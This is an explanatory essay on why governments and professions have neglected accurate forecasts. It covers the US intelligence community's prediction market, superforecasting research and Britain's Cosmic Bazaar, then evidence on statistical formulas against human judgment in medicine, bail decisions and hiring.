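In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, helped to launch a prediction market on their classified network. Officials traded points instead of dollars, because real money might have created conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it, or about 44 each. Boredom, which drove traders away from some corporate markets, was therefore not the main problem here.

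IARPA also ran an unclassified competition from 2010 to 2015, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which paid teams of researchers to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' team, the Good Judgment Project, identified the superforecasters during this competition. In a talk with the same title as his 2015 book, *Superforecasting*, Tetlock mentioned that senior intelligence officials had opposed the project and that younger staff had pushed it through.

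The winning team asked people to state probabilities directly, which is easier than trading. It trained them to use base rates and avoid common biases, grouped them into teams, and gave the best forecasters more weight in the average. An algorithm then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former British intelligence officer, gives examples in which 80% became 95% and 30% became 15%. Squaring the odds has almost the same effect:

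- 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%
- 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 49, or 16%

This adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things. If several people each reach 80% for a different reason, someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them. If they have all read the same newspaper article, the adjustment only makes the crowd overconfident.

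### Whether the crowds beat the analysts

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The project's forecasters did better even though they used public information and the market's participants could read secret reports.

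Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, so the popular version of this finding, that superforecasters are 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secrets, goes too far. The comparison on the 139 questions was between a market price and a carefully designed algorithm applied to forecasts from a mixture of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Some of the gap may come from how each system combined its forecasts, and the same algorithm might have improved the analysts' results.

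It was more useful for officials to know whether the market was more accurate than the reports they already received. In a study published in 2018, researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports that experts from several agencies had written between 2012 and 2014. The forecasts were expressed in words. In an example the researchers made up, a report uses the phrase "cannot rule out" about a confrontation between two armed groups. The matching market question is whether fighting between them will kill at least 100 people in a week before a certain date.

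The researchers needed numerical probabilities to score the reports, so they used five experienced analysts. The analysts first gave their own probability for each event they were assigned, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The reports were often too vague to interpret consistently. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, at least two readers' estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

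| Source of the probability | Average gap between forecast and outcome |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 30 points |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading the report | 37 points |
| Reader's interpretation of the report, allowing for later news | 39 points |
| Reader's interpretation of the report as written | 42 points |

Answering 50% every time would have produced a gap of 50 points. The market had an advantage because its forecasts came weeks or months after the reports, but this probably doesn't explain its whole lead. The lead was no larger when the delay was longer, and the market also beat the interpretations that allowed for later news. The market was still far from reliable. Of 15 events it gave roughly a 70% chance, only 4 happened.

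A psychologist who had often criticised traditional intelligence analysis reanalysed the data and found the comparison unconvincing. The readers had just written down their own forecasts, which are hard to put aside when interpreting a vague report. Their interpretations tended to follow their own opinions, with a correlation of 0.52. Accuracy also varied greatly among the five, with Brier scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so different readers could have made the same reports look much better or worse. On this view, the study mostly compared the market with five analysts rather than with the reports.

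The correlation could also exist because the readers and the reports' writers had access to much of the same intelligence and would often have agreed anyway. It is harder to dismiss the critic's other finding, that the readers' own forecasts, measured by the Brier score, were not significantly less accurate than the market's, although each reader had worked alone. The market's traders could also choose which questions to answer and when, which analysts writing for a policymaker can't do.

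The critic proposed giving the same questions to analysts and to the market, which would be a much fairer test. Without that test, it was reasonable to think the market was useful but not clearly better than a good analyst. The study also appeared only two years before the market closed, so an official who ignored the market in 2014 had no published proof that it beat the agencies' own reports. AI forecasters have a similar gap in their record, because public contests compare them with other forecasters and not with the papers ministers read.

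### How the market closed

One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, or one or two a year. The same interviewee thought the market's output was hard to cite in the form the agencies' rules required. Citations may understate the market's influence, because analysts could look at a price without mentioning it. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE's methods into finished reports, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material.

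No agency wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of developing new ones. The funding ran out in 2020.

### What 25 officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. They had spent a median of 12 years in government, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to ambassador and national security adviser. The researchers compared the interviewees' answers with five possible obstacles drawn from earlier research.

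| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't act on a number |
| Ignorance of the tools' accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and their readers don't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
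| Opacity | 2 (8%) | People distrust a method they don't understand |

"Bureaucratic politics" covers two different problems. Some interviewees described a lack of ownership. One said that when everyone in government is responsible for something, nobody is, and another thought that only a law would get the tools used. Other interviewees described fear. The market gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's, which challenged the hierarchy. One interviewee speculated that mid-level officials dreaded a system that would record their mistakes. The second group's accounts support Hanson's theory that accurate forecasts threaten people, though those who felt threatened seem to have been analysts and middle managers more often than leaders.

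Those who blamed a lack of interest mostly thought that the forecasts didn't help with decisions. One said that few important foreign policy choices depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is doubtful as a general rule, since a government might evacuate an embassy at 40% but not at 20%. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which more precise probabilities influenced national security professionals' decisions. A better-founded complaint was that the platforms' questions covered what could be measured instead of what policymakers needed to know. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same complaint about IARPA's tournaments.

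Forecasting is also only part of an intelligence analyst's job, as Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* points out. Policymakers also want to know what is happening now and why, which they can't learn from a market price. The 2018 study found some evidence that the written reports explained this well. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts away from a report's apparent conclusion, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. The readers had apparently learned from the report's analysis while rejecting its prediction.

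Of the interviewees, 48% thought that ignorance of the tools' accuracy had held back their adoption. This supports the view that a proven record will win adoption, since a public record can correct that ignorance. One analyst admitted not having known that the market was valuable "at all", and had assumed its users were bored people without a real job. Another interviewee thought that the agencies had tried the tools too early, before Tetlock's 2015 book made them famous.

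But others doubted evidence of accuracy would be enough. One said showing policymakers how to act on the forecasts was harder and more important. The interviewee who had estimated the number of citations thought a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would help more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

### How far to trust the interviews

The percentages are less precise than they look. The question that most affected the results asked how new forecasting programmes could get past the research stage and become permanent, not why the market had failed. When an interviewee recommended finding a powerful sponsor, the researchers had to infer that the market closed because it lacked one, which the interviewee may not have meant. They also coded answers generously, counting each interviewee towards 1.8 obstacles on average.

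The sample was small, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through connections with forecasting projects. They deliberately interviewed only people who already knew about the market or ACE, so the interviews could easily understate how many officials had never heard of either. People who like forecasting tools may also prefer blaming bureaucrats to admitting that the tools had faults.

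Even with a random sample of 25, the 48% figure would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The differences among the three leading obstacles are too small to rank them, but the gap between those three and the other two is much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

This gap counts against the idea that officials rejected the forecasts mainly because they couldn't see the reasoning behind them. A market price shows almost none of the reasoning behind it, yet only two people raised the problem. However, the coding may understate the concern. One interviewee said that readers struggled with probabilities without an explanation of the logic behind them, and Samotin and colleagues discuss this under lack of interest, not opacity. When they asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast, most answers were about the method. Officials who hardly used the market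 also had little reason to form a view on how transparent it was.

If opacity was a minor reason agencies did not use accurate forecasts, AI's ability to explain its forecasts will help only a little by making them less opaque. Explanations could still make a forecast more relevant, because a policymaker who knows what is driving a risk may see how to reduce it.

### The market that never opened

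An earlier American project ended before it could build a track record. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Policy Analysis Market, which Robin Hanson had helped design. Traders would have bet on political and military events in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it a day after the announcement, amid outrage at the idea that people might profit from terrorism.

Its critics objected to the betting, and evidence of accuracy would probably not have satisfied them. AI forecasts avoid this objection because they don't require anyone to profit from an attack. But the episode shows how quickly a forecasting project can become a political liability, and a leaked AI forecast of an ally's assassination could embarrass a politician just as much.

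### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

Britain started its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market closed. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. Unlike the American market, the tournament belongs to an office responsible for improving analysis, the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

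Cosmic Bazaar used only public information, and its forecasters were anonymous, which may have made mistakes less embarrassing. Arc Digital reports that 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts, that about 200 of them took part regularly, and that 30 to 40 questions were open at a time. One aim was to make analysts think about longer-range events, which they tend to neglect when dealing with immediate crises.

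By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. That month INFER, a crowd forecasting programme that supports the US government, announced that the two programmes would ask their forecasters identical questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet (INFER, 2023). INFER closed the joint questions on 1 January 2024. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar has continued since then.

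Cosmic Bazaar shows that an intelligence service can run a scored tournament for several years without senior staff shutting it down. But the government has not published the results, so it is unclear whether ministers used the forecasts. According to Arc Digital, it was too early to judge the tournament's effect.

### Neglect more than fear

Two explanations together best fit the American history. The forecasts seldom answered questions policymakers were asking, and the agencies gave nobody a good reason to use them. These problems reinforced each other, because analysts had little to gain by citing forecasts that no senior official wanted, and officials were unlikely to start wanting forecasts that never appeared in their reports. Samotin and colleagues consider policymakers' lack of interest the more fundamental problem. Many of their interviewees thought one powerful champion could solve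 it, for example by asking to see a crowd forecast in each report.

Fear probably contributed. Tetlock blames it for the end of the American tournaments, which he thinks exposed the inaccuracy of experienced professionals. He knows the programmes well, though he also led the team that exposed this inaccuracy. The market's end fits neglect better than fear. Officials who felt seriously threatened would have had reason to close it early, but the agencies let it run for a decade and then failed to find an organisation to host it. However, they may have tolerated the market because they could easily ignore it.

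Distrust of algorithms can't be the main reason the agencies neglected these forecasts, because the forecasts came from their own staff. Officials may also distrust forecasts made by machines, but they can neglect good forecasts without such distrust. A government's failure to use AI forecasts would therefore not by itself be evidence of algorithm aversion.

The neglect was partly reasonable caution, because the market's advantage over analysts was so uncertain. But a cautious agency would normally run a better test, perhaps like the one the critic proposed. The interviewees who raised accuracy described people who didn't know the market's record or had never seen the point of it, not people who had examined it and found it too weak.

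### From crowds to AI

American interest in forecasting outlasted the market. In June 2022, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen noted in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* that the National Intelligence Council had announced a new pilot of a crowd forecasting platform. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023), MITRE urged the agencies to adopt such platforms, partly because the platforms encourage people to share information. The crowd forecasting platform INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

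The latest proposal is to fit forecasting into the work that analysts already do. In May 2026, RAND published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which recommends combining forecasting with established techniques rather than replacing them. These techniques include scenario planning, in which analysts describe several possible futures, and red teaming, in which they argue from an opponent's point of view.

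This approach addresses the complaints in the interviews well. An analyst who has written three scenarios for a neighbouring country's election already knows why each one matters, and a probability for each would help a minister decide which to prepare for first. Experts also find forecasting less threatening when it is presented as an addition to their work. But an addition is easy to leave out when a deadline is close, unless a superior asks for it.

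Samotin and colleagues expected AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles as the crowds. Agencies seldom disclose what their analysts use on classified networks, so outsiders can't easily tell how far AI forecasters have already overcome these obstacles. Some should be smaller for AI, since an official can ask an AI system her own question and have it explain its answer. Demand for AI also seems higher, since most of the security officials surveyed in 2026 named intelligence analysis among the functions AI could help most.

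AI doesn't solve the problem of ownership, however, because someone still has to check the system's record, answer for its mistakes and pay for a version that can read secret reports. An analyst who has written in a draft that a coup is unlikely also has no more reason to report an AI forecast of 40% than a market price of 40%.

A rule could require analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees about such a rule, and 60% supported it. Supporters thought it would stop senior staff from hiding dissent as a report moved up the hierarchy. AI would make the rule much easier to apply, because the prediction market covered only some questions, while an AI system could produce a forecast for every prediction in every report. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality, and AI could make this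 problem worse by giving them many more forecasts to address.

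## Statistical prediction in medicine, courts and companies

The American intelligence agencies had a prediction market for ten years, and its advantage over ordinary analysts was uncertain. Doctors, judges and managers have had statistical formulas for much longer, with a far stronger record of accuracy. That record was not enough to make these professions hand most of their routine predictions to formulas decades ago. Many organisations instead gave their staff a formula and let them override it, so researchers can measure how often people depart from the formula and whether they are right to.

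### Burgess, Meehl and the 136 studies

Statistical prediction combines the facts of a case by a fixed rule, so the same facts always produce the same answer. In what psychologists call clinical prediction, a person looks over the facts and forms a judgment. Statistical prediction can still use human impressions, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, as long as the rule combines them.

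The earliest known comparison of statistical and expert prediction dates from 1928, when the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 parolees. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

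Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all but one, which Meehl credited to the clinicians and which later turned out to contain a statistical error. In a 1941 study, psychiatrists predicted which of five outcomes 343 patients with schizophrenia would have after electroshock therapy. They were correct for about 45% of the patients, and a 30-item scale was correct for about 81%. Many of the items were the psychiatrists' own vague impressions, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral", so the scale's advantage came largely from how it combined those impressions.

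Grove and his co-authors later searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that compared the two methods at predicting health or human behaviour. They found 136, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failure. They counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
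| About equally accurate | 64 | 47% |
| Human clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of this work by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. The humans often had more information than the formulas and never had less, so the comparison favoured them if anything. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well they did against the formulas. The eight studies in which the humans did better had nothing obvious in common, which suggests that luck and extra information explain most of those results.

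A doctor could fairly reply that the formula made no practical difference to accuracy in half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. A more important limit for AI forecasting is that all of these studies concern events that happen repeatedly to similar people, like the thousands of cases a parole board sees, and not rare events like a coup, which a foreign minister may face once in her career.

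### Why crude formulas do well

People find it hard to weigh many facts at once, and they don't apply their own weights consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this inconsistency in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who read patients' personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments, without using the true diagnoses. Every equation predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician it was based on, because it applied that clinician's approach in the same way each time. Grove and Meehl report that researchers have repeated this result in 15 studies, though the improvement is small.

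Inconsistency makes a doctor's predictions less accurate. Suppose her approach, applied perfectly, would produce predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Fatigue and distraction add random noise, so her actual judgments have a correlation of only 0.8 with those predictions. If the noise is unrelated to the outcome, her judgments have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the outcome.

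The weights matter surprisingly little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined formulas whose weights nobody had fitted to data. One predicted whether a couple was happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. In another example, people's predictions of students' grades at the University of Illinois had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas that counted each fact in the right direction but otherwise weighted the facts at random reached 0.51, and giving every fact the same weight reached 0.60.

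Equal weights work because formulas that use the same facts tend to rank people in nearly the same order. Take two facts, measured on the same scale, that have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. One formula adds them together and another counts the first fact twice:

correlation between the two formulas = (3 + 3 × 0.3) / √[(2 + 2 × 0.3)(5 + 4 × 0.3)] ≈ 0.97

Doubling a weight therefore changes very little. Most of the skill lies in choosing which facts to include, and Dawes thought people were good at that.

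### The clinicians' objections

By 1996 the evidence had been accumulating for 68 years, but most professionals still relied on judgment. Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections they had heard from clinicians. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Objection | Grove and Meehl's answer |
|---|---|
| We use both methods. | When they disagree about an applicant, a committee still has to admit or reject him. |
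| The formula comes from a different clinic. | Nobody has tested the local clinicians' judgment either, and a clerk could check the formula on a few hundred cases. |
| The studies don't apply to me. | If only one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula, nobody can claim to be one of them without keeping score. |
| Statistics are about groups, and my patient is unique. | The same patient would want to know how many people die during an operation before agreeing to it. |
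| I want to change what happens, not predict it. | Choosing a treatment means predicting what it will do. |
| Formulas are dehumanising. | Using a less accurate method because it feels warmer serves the clinician, not the patient. |
| Clinicians would improve with feedback. | In one study, 861 rounds of feedback left them well behind a simple formula, and feedback can improve formulas too. |
| The world changes, so formulas go out of date. | So does a clinician's experience, and a formula is easier to recheck. |
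| Formulas cost too much. | Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a clerk with a formula. |

Most of these answers are sound, and they apply equally to a leader who trusts her own unscored hunches over an AI forecast. But Grove and Meehl are rather scornful, calling one objection narcissistic and another immoral, which probably persuaded few skeptics.

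They thought resistance came partly from fear of losing work, pride in professional skill and dislike of being beaten by computers. But they considered poor scientific education the biggest cause, since many psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers didn't know that anyone had compared the two methods. These professionals resemble the American intelligence analysts who had never heard of their prediction market's record. This gives the optimists some hope, because ignorance is easier to correct than fear. However, Meehl's book had been in print for 42 years by then, so publishing a record doesn't guarantee that the people it concerns will learn of it.

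Grove and Meehl took most seriously the objection that a person may know something important that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would override the formula in that case. Psychologists still call such facts "broken legs".

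Grove and Meehl reply that most supposed broken legs are not good reasons to override the formula. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and a clinician agrees with it on 80 cases and overrides it on 20. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If she is right on 8 of the 20, the formula is right on the other 12, and her total is 70 − 12 + 8 = 66. She would need to be right on more than 10 to beat the formula. Since clinicians hardly ever beat formulas, their overrides must usually be wrong.

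Grove and Meehl admit that this argument covers overrides in general, not every kind of override. The 20 disagreements might include 4 genuine broken legs, on which the clinician is right every time, and 16 cases in which she weighed the facts badly. Telling her never to override would lose the 4 good decisions. Grove and Meehl advised following the formula by default and departing from it only for something as clear as a hip cast. In 1996 they knew of no study that tested this. Since then, economists have studied overrides closely, mostly in courts and companies.

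### Doctors and diagnostic computers

In the early 1970s, a computer program diagnosed patients who arrived at a Leeds hospital with sudden stomach pain more accurately than senior doctors did. *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (de Dombal et al., 1972) reports that the program was right in 91.8% of 304 cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The program calculated the probability of appendicitis and several other conditions from each patient's symptoms and how often those symptoms had occurred in earlier cases.

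A much larger trial followed in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients (Adams et al., British Medical Journal, 1986). Doctors used the program in about 75% of possible cases. Their initial diagnoses were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.6% before they had the program. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The doctors also began to fill in a standard form and receive feedback on their diagnoses, so the program may explain only part of the improvement.

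Even with these results, the program never became a routine part of emergency medicine. Most of the doctors in the trial used it, so hostility to machines alone probably doesn't explain this. Someone had to collect a long list of symptoms and type them in, and a hospital had to keep paying for that after the researchers left. The intelligence agencies' market similarly ended when nobody wanted to run it.

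Today's AI needs much less typing, but doctors don't automatically benefit from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

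The experiment used tidy written cases, which suit a language model better than real patients on a busy ward do. The doctors also hadn't seen a track record for GPT-4 on such cases, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have ignored a proven system. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but that alone won't help if doctors consult them and then keep their original diagnosis.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) summarises a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more likely to reach the right decision on average, unless the radiologists also received contextual information. The paper also cites research on the treatment of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, which found that most of doctors' departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification and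 that many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

Some departures from medical guidelines may be wise. In another study that Angelova and her co-authors cite, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have strong reasons to choose well for themselves and their families, so this may reflect expertise that the guidelines don't capture, though it could also reflect overconfidence.

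### A tool that failed in a new hospital

Some clinicians resist predictive tools because the tools don't work. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

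The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When one patient had sepsis and another didn't, the model scored the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

A nurse in Michigan who learned to ignore the alerts would have been responding sensibly to experience. Grove and Meehl had argued that a formula developed elsewhere would usually still outperform local clinicians, even if it lost some accuracy in the new setting. That may be true when the formula's advantage is large and well tested, but Epic's customers had little independent evidence that its tool had any advantage. The Michigan researchers checked the tool on local cases, as Grove and Meehl recommended to anyone in doubt, but hospitals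 would have been wiser to do this before switching it on.

### Bail decisions in New York and Kentucky

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and in many places their main task is to predict who will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on data from New York City, where 758,027 defendants had faced this decision over five years. Using a simulation, they estimated that letting the algorithm decide could have cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. A city would see these gains only if its judges followed the algorithm's recommendations.

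A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores a mandatory part of every bail decision, but nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and ignoring them carried no penalty. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and failures to appear and crime before trial also rose. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016.

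Kentucky's law is the clearest evidence that officials may not use a tool even when their government has formally adopted it. The state required its officials to consider the prediction in every case, which is more than any optimist about AI forecasting expects a government to do. But it gave them no reason to keep considering it once it was no longer new. Judges also rarely learn whether a defendant they jailed would have behaved well if released, so they had little chance to discover that the score predicted behavior better than they did.

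Virginia offers judges risk scores when they sentence offenders. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of the scores varied greatly, and that surveyed judges were divided on whether to use them at all.

### Scores as cover

Judges may pay more attention to a score if it protects them from blame. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which Kentucky's bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. The judges therefore learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendations. Albright suggests that the recommendations gave judges a way to share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

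This is rare field evidence on the extra blame that a decision-maker risks by following a machine. Bail judges probably risked less blame by following the recommendation than by deciding alone, because the state had endorsed it. A minister consulting a commercial AI system has no such endorsement. Governments could therefore increase the use of AI forecasts by giving them official standing, though this would increase the use of bad forecasts as much as good ones.

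Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more but did not noticeably improve their decisions.

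Some judges use risk scores mainly to justify what they want to do. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described how they dealt with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public pressure. They cited the scores selectively, to help justify harsher decisions. A politician could treat AI forecasts the same way, quoting only those that support her policy. Counting how often a forecast appears in speeches or documents would then overstate its influence.

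### Whether judges' overrides help

The most careful study of overrides, by Angelova and colleagues, examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores came from a simple points system based on factors such as age and past convictions. This system predicted misconduct almost as well as a complex machine-learning model.

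| Algorithm's recommendation | How often judges overrode it |
|---|---|
| Release | 12% |
| Detain | 54% |
| All cases | 18% |

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, her 85 are compared with the 85 who have the lowest risk scores. She does better than the algorithm if fewer of the defendants she releases miss court or get arrested again.

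But nobody can observe how the defendants she detained would have behaved. The court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, fitted a line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then did the same for defendants below each score cutoff to see how the algorithm would have done at different release rates.

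The judges' overrides increased defendants' misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better and also made fairer decisions. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

These estimates depend on extending the line correctly, though other ways of extending it gave similar results. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but elsewhere a judge who appears to predict badly may have another legitimate aim, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. Similarly, a minister who departs from a forecast may care about an outcome that the forecast didn't cover.

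### Fairness and court scores

People also object to court risk scores because their errors can harm some groups more than others. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime over the next two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. COMPAS's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

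Both claims can be true at once. In the invented example below, a score labels people high risk or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people are later arrested, so the score is equally well calibrated for each, but Group A has a higher overall arrest rate.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, later arrested | 450 | 150 |
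| High risk, not arrested | 300 | 100 |
| Low risk, later arrested | 50 | 150 |
| Low risk, not arrested | 200 | 600 |
| Share of people never arrested whom the score called high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

Someone in group A who would never have been arrested is more than four times as likely to get a high-risk label as someone in group B who also would never have been arrested. No score can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also produce these false alarms at the same rate, unless the groups have the same arrest rate or the predictions are perfect. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a formula trained on arrests will rate them as higher risk.

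A judge who distrusts the score for these reasons disagrees about what it should achieve, or about whether it measures the right thing. She isn't protecting her ego, and a longer record of accurate predictions wouldn't answer her objection. But rejecting the score doesn't make her own decisions fair. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities compared with New York's judges. An earlier study by Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

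The problem is less serious for forecasts of wars and elections, which don't usually sort individuals in this way. It arises again when a government uses AI to predict which neighbourhoods will riot or which benefit claimants will commit fraud.

### Hiring tests

Companies have a simpler aim than courts and can measure it in money, which might make managers more willing to use an accurate formula. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired low-skilled workers for a job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Staff turnover was a serious problem, and the typical worker left after 99 days. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they liked.

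Sites introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test increased new workers' time in the job by just over 25%, so recruiters must have given its results some weight. Unlike in Kentucky's courts, the benefit seemed to grow over time, perhaps because recruiters were learning to use the test.

Recruiters still often hired against the ratings, with an average exception rate of 22% across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants. An exception is counted each time a higher-rated applicant is passed over for a lower-rated one, and the rate is the number of exceptions divided by the most possible. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and one yellow. She has passed over seven greens for the yellow, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, the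 most possible, so her exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%.

Hoffman and colleagues found that workers hired by recruiters who made exceptions to the test more often left sooner, even when the applicants had similar ratings. These recruiters should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions only when they had spotted something the test missed. They also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, since their exceptions had no apparent link with higher output per hour at the companies that measured it.

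The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the researchers could see who was hired but not who had turned down a job. A recruiter whose green applicants all went elsewhere would look as if she had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this with several comparisons. Their result is also consistent with some exceptions being right. A recruiter may have good information about some applicants and poor judgment about others, and her bad exceptions may do more harm than her good ones do good.

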